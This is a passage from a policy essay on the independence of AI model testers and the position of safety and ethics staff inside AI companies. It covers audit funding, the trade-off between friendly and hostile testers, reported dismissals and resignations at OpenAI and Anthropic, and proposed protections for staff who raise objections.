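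OpenAI presents its four pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If an embedded research group can count as the outside auditor, an audit under the accord may be anything from a deep investigation to a brief look at some paperwork. The European Union has also not settled who should qualify as an outside evaluator. In June 2026 its AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications it should require, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

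An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay for assessments through a common fund, much like Gujarat's central pool. It calls for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund with money from its founding members. This would prevent any one company from withholding a fee after a bad report, but the companies could still jointly favor lenient assessors. Somebody outside the industry would therefore need to run the fund and assign the work.

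### Friendly testers with access, hostile testers without it

A company can refuse access to a tester it considers hostile, who then has to wait for the finished product, when it is too late to veto the release. A friendly tester can examine a model while the company can still change it, and may get frank answers from the people who built it. The company will also be more willing to accept bad news from someone it trusts. But a friendly tester may soften the report to be invited back.

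Suppose a friendly tester with deep access has a 60 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in a model, while a hostile tester without access has a 15 percent chance but always reports what they find. The friendly tester is more likely to expose the flaw if they report more than a quarter of what they find. Under the usual system, Gujarat's auditors reported only roughly one particulate violation in eight. At that rate, the friendly tester would have about a 7 percent chance of exposing the flaw. If better terms cut concealment by 80 percent, that chance would rise to about 49 percent.

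By these numbers, accepting a friendly tester in return for access is worthwhile, but only if the terms keep the tester honest. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which a hostile tester is more likely to raise. It also leaves out the deterrent effect of hostile outsiders, since a friendly tester who hides a flaw risks embarrassment if a critic finds it after release. The public therefore has a reason to want both kinds of tester, though companies have some reason to keep hostile ones out of their offices.

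Prendergast's model suggests that a hostile tester with full access might find the most problems, but a company will not willingly give its secrets to an opponent. A law or a contract could require it to admit any qualified tester who passed a security check. The company could then object to a tester for being a spy or working for a competitor, but not for being a critic.

OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce already separates testing from the power to veto. Transluce looks for faults, and the safety committee, which can halt a release, gets the full findings. This partly makes up for the committee's reliance on management for information. The arrangement would help more if the committee chose the testers, set their access and paid them from a budget that management could not cut. Testers who wanted to be invited back would then have to satisfy the committee, which needs to hear about flaws,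 rather than the managers who want to release the model.

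## Safety and ethics staff inside AI companies

Safety and ethics staff know more about a company's models than almost any outsider, because they can spend months testing them and talk every day to the people who build them. But most can only advise, and the managers whose projects they slow down have a large say in who gets promoted. They also have more to lose than outside testers, who may never be invited back if they annoy the developer. An employee who does so can lose their salary, shares and career.

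### What ethics staff told interviewers

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. The interviews are more than three years old, but they describe the position of an internal critic in unusual detail. The names below are pseudonyms.

The ethics staff seldom met open hostility. Product teams were friendly and often offered to help until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Morgan, a former engineer, said that no vice president would defend a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch." Many teams also came for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company's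 algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large firms whether their companies had an AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team.

Critics also had to make their case in financial terms. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products unchanged than by making them less engaging. He never saw anyone find any. A veto would shift the burden of proof to the product team, which would have to show that its system was safe enough. James also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganizations like this hurt ethics staff more than most employees, because people without formal power depend on colleagues who trust them.

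Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. He described the pressure of having to tell a team to "pull the plug," and said companies put this pressure on people "who are often not senior enough to be making those decisions." Several interviewees thought staff from marginalized groups felt it most. These staff were often the most committed to the work, and some colleagues treated them with contempt.

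These interviews show how the strain arises but not how common it is. Ali and colleagues did not measure burnout or compare the interviewees with another group, such as security engineers. They approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or privacy concerns. The most frightened employees may therefore be missing, so the interviews may understate the strain, though people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

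### Harmful material and being ignored

The complaints in these interviews are about being ignored, but red teams also face the strain of reading disturbing material. To find out whether a model will describe torture or sexual abuse, someone has to ask it to and then read the answer. A veto would not ease that strain. A company can ease it with shorter shifts, counseling and regular moves to other work, though these measures would not have helped Dave.

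The same person can be distressed by abusive material and frustrated that the company ignores their findings. A tester who spends weeks reading abusive output, and then watches the company release the model unchanged, may feel that the reading was for nothing. Surveys of burnout among AI safety staff should therefore ask about distress and frustration separately. Otherwise a company might offer counseling to people who mainly want someone to act on their findings.

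### The dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

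Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. Her inbox mixed the two accounts, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. According to the letter, Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

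OpenAI said "a thorough investigation found" that the AI safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

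Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the rules and when it adopted them, without revealing whatever the researchers allegedly mishandled. IT department records could confirm or contradict much of Wang's story.

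A company needs to be able to dismiss a safety researcher who leaks secrets, some of which could help an attacker. But safety staff routinely handle sensitive information, and some of them have to share it with outsiders. If the rules are vague, a manager who wants to get rid of one of them can probably find a breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's erotic mode but gave another reason, which raises similar doubt about the motive. Even if the stated reason for a dismissal is true, colleagues who cannot check it may decide to keep quiet.

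Korbak and colleagues were most worried about the effect on the people who remained. If conduct that was normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, had earlier made similar complaints to Fortune (2024). He described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish.

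The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. They also feared that OpenAI would limit what outsiders could see, and Apollo has since complained about such limits.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes a post in which he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money to say this.

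Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and not on the safety staff. His departure therefore removed someone who was making the models more capable. He complained that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, but he did not call Anthropic's safety work insincere.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, largely agreed with him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates blunt talk about risk in general, but not necessarily an employee who tries to stop a particular model.

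Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, though *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the heads of the leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. A tenth researcher who resigns with the same warning will probably get far less attention than the first, unless they can describe something specific that the company did.

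### Whether to stay

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks that people who put safety first should leave frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who built on his work, Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, since their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he loved his research and could not face the idea that it might do harm. This is a first-hand account of capture by a shared outlook, and it is a reason to doubt employees who are sure they can stay without changing their minds.

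Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has a stake, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and wants these researchers to join efforts like it. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which strengthens his case in one respect, because people who leave now have somewhere else to work.

The simplest argument against refusing these jobs is that the company will hire someone else. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that many talented engineers want them, and that a replacement would be just as able but would not care whether AI might end humanity. An insider can also steer research toward methods that might work on much more powerful systems. Halberstadt adds that if a company crosses a line, resigning carries more weight than having refused the job, particularly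 if several people resign together. He advises people to state their red lines publicly before they start.

This argument makes both leaving and staying look less useful. Suppose a worried researcher gets a company to fix three serious faults a year, and an equally skilled replacement who is not worried would get two fixed. Staying gets one more fault fixed a year, and the researcher should compare that with what they could do at METR or LawZero. The argument is weaker for a large group than for one person. A company can replace one expert on deceptive models fairly easily, but it may struggle to replace thirty in the same month.

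Scott Alexander makes a more strategic case for staying in *Against SURA* (2026). He accepts that a worldwide pause in AI development would be the best outcome and that people should work for it. But if the race continues, he wants the leading companies to take the danger seriously. A company six months ahead of its careless rivals could spend those six months on safety research instead of making its models more powerful, and release its system only when the others were about to catch up. That plan needs good safety teams and leaders who will give up the lead. Alexander thinks quitting sacrifices this chance and makes a pause only slightly more likely, if at all.

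His plan depends on whether safety staff could make a company stop when the time came. If they can only advise, their presence may do little more than reassure everyone that the company will do the right thing. They would have a much stronger reason to stay if they could delay the next model. Coxon told *Time* that many of his former colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. People who think this way would be unlikely to make a company give up its lead.

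Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that many former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take over if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He doubts that politicians will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he hopes to make that visible through his work at METR. An evaluator who has worked inside a developer knows where problems tend to be, though Benton will see only what the companies agree to show METR.

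If every doubter at a company takes Bengio's advice and leaves, the remaining staff may come to resemble the unanimous groups in the pilot experiment, which seldom corrected a shared mistake. Outsiders will also have fewer people inside the company to warn them.

### Would a veto make the job easier?

A veto would directly address the complaint about being ignored. Ayesha, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, wanted ethics staff to have the authority to require changes before a launch. A few interviewees worked at companies with something close to this, where every product was assessed at the start of development and sensitive uses needed a committee's approval. These interviewees usually liked the arrangement. Nine members of Axon's board resigned after the company bypassed them, which fits the idea that being ignored drives people out.

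Dave had too little power to protect himself, but he also disliked being the one who might have to decide. A veto would have given him that power, but it would also have made the decision entirely his.

A skeptic with a veto could face considerable blame. In the earlier invented example, four out of five projects that the independent skeptic blocks are good, so a team that complained about a refusal would usually be right, even when the veto was worthwhile overall. The skeptic would see those teams at work but would never meet the people whom the other refusals had saved from harm. The skeptic would also be blamed for mistaken approvals, and could not point to a memo of objection as an overruled adviser can.

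There is very little direct evidence on which strain is worse. It consists of a few favorable remarks about committees from people who may not have sat on them, and Ali and colleagues did not compare staff with a veto to staff without one. A company that introduced a veto could learn a good deal by surveying its reviewers before and after, and by recording how many quit.

It seems sensible to give the veto to a committee instead of one employee, so that colleagues cannot blame a single person. Clear rules would also help, because an engineer has less to explain when OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms requires stopping a training run than when the decision rests on a hunch.

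### Protecting people who object

A company could protect a safety reviewer by appointing them for a fixed term, such as four years, and allowing removal only for misconduct. The reviewer would then not have to please a manager every year. But the protection depends on who decides what counts as misconduct. OpenAI says it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for misconduct, so a fixed term might not have saved their jobs.

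Under German law, an employer can dismiss a member of the works council only for serious cause and with the consent of the council or, failing that, of a labor court. An AI company could similarly require its board's safety committee to hear both sides and approve the dismissal of any senior safety employee. The company could still suspend the person's access to secrets immediately. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety committee about their dismissals only after they had lost their jobs.

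Some safety staff can already reach the board, but doing so can be risky. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he shared a memo about weak security with the directors after a major incident and received an official warning from HR for it. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking information. This is his side of the story, but a reporting line is of little use if the company can punish people for using it. The board would have to forbid such punishment in writing and hear complaints itself.

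Anonymous reporting avoids some of this danger. When current and former employees complained in 2024 about how AI companies treated people who raised concerns, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)). Hotlines work better for a widespread problem than for a test result that only four people have seen, since managers can easily guess which of the four called.

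Whistleblower law has a different gap. In their open letter, printed by VentureBeat, the employees argued that ordinary protections cover reports of illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. California addressed part of this gap in 2025 with SB 53, which forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It would not protect an employee who worried that a chatbot would make lonely adults dependent on it, or one who took a concern to METR, a private nonprofit.

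Rotation suits people who read disturbing material better than it suits reviewers who can block projects. It could keep a reviewer from growing too close to one product team. But a reviewer who returns to ordinary engineering after two years may end up working for someone whose project they blocked, and will know of that risk from their first day as a reviewer. The company would have to guarantee reviewers a job in another part of the business. It should also let them finish cases they have begun, or a team could delay until a strict reviewer rotated out.

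Korbak and colleagues made a more modest request that OpenAI could easily meet. They asked it to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A researcher could then check the rule before sending a document to METR, and a board or a court could check it if the company later dismissed that researcher. Pay can also discourage staff from objecting. Coxon could afford to walk away from his shares, but a colleague with a mortgage might wait two months for shares to vest before objecting, and by then the model could be on sale. Companies could weaken the incentive to wait by letting safety staff's shares vest every month.
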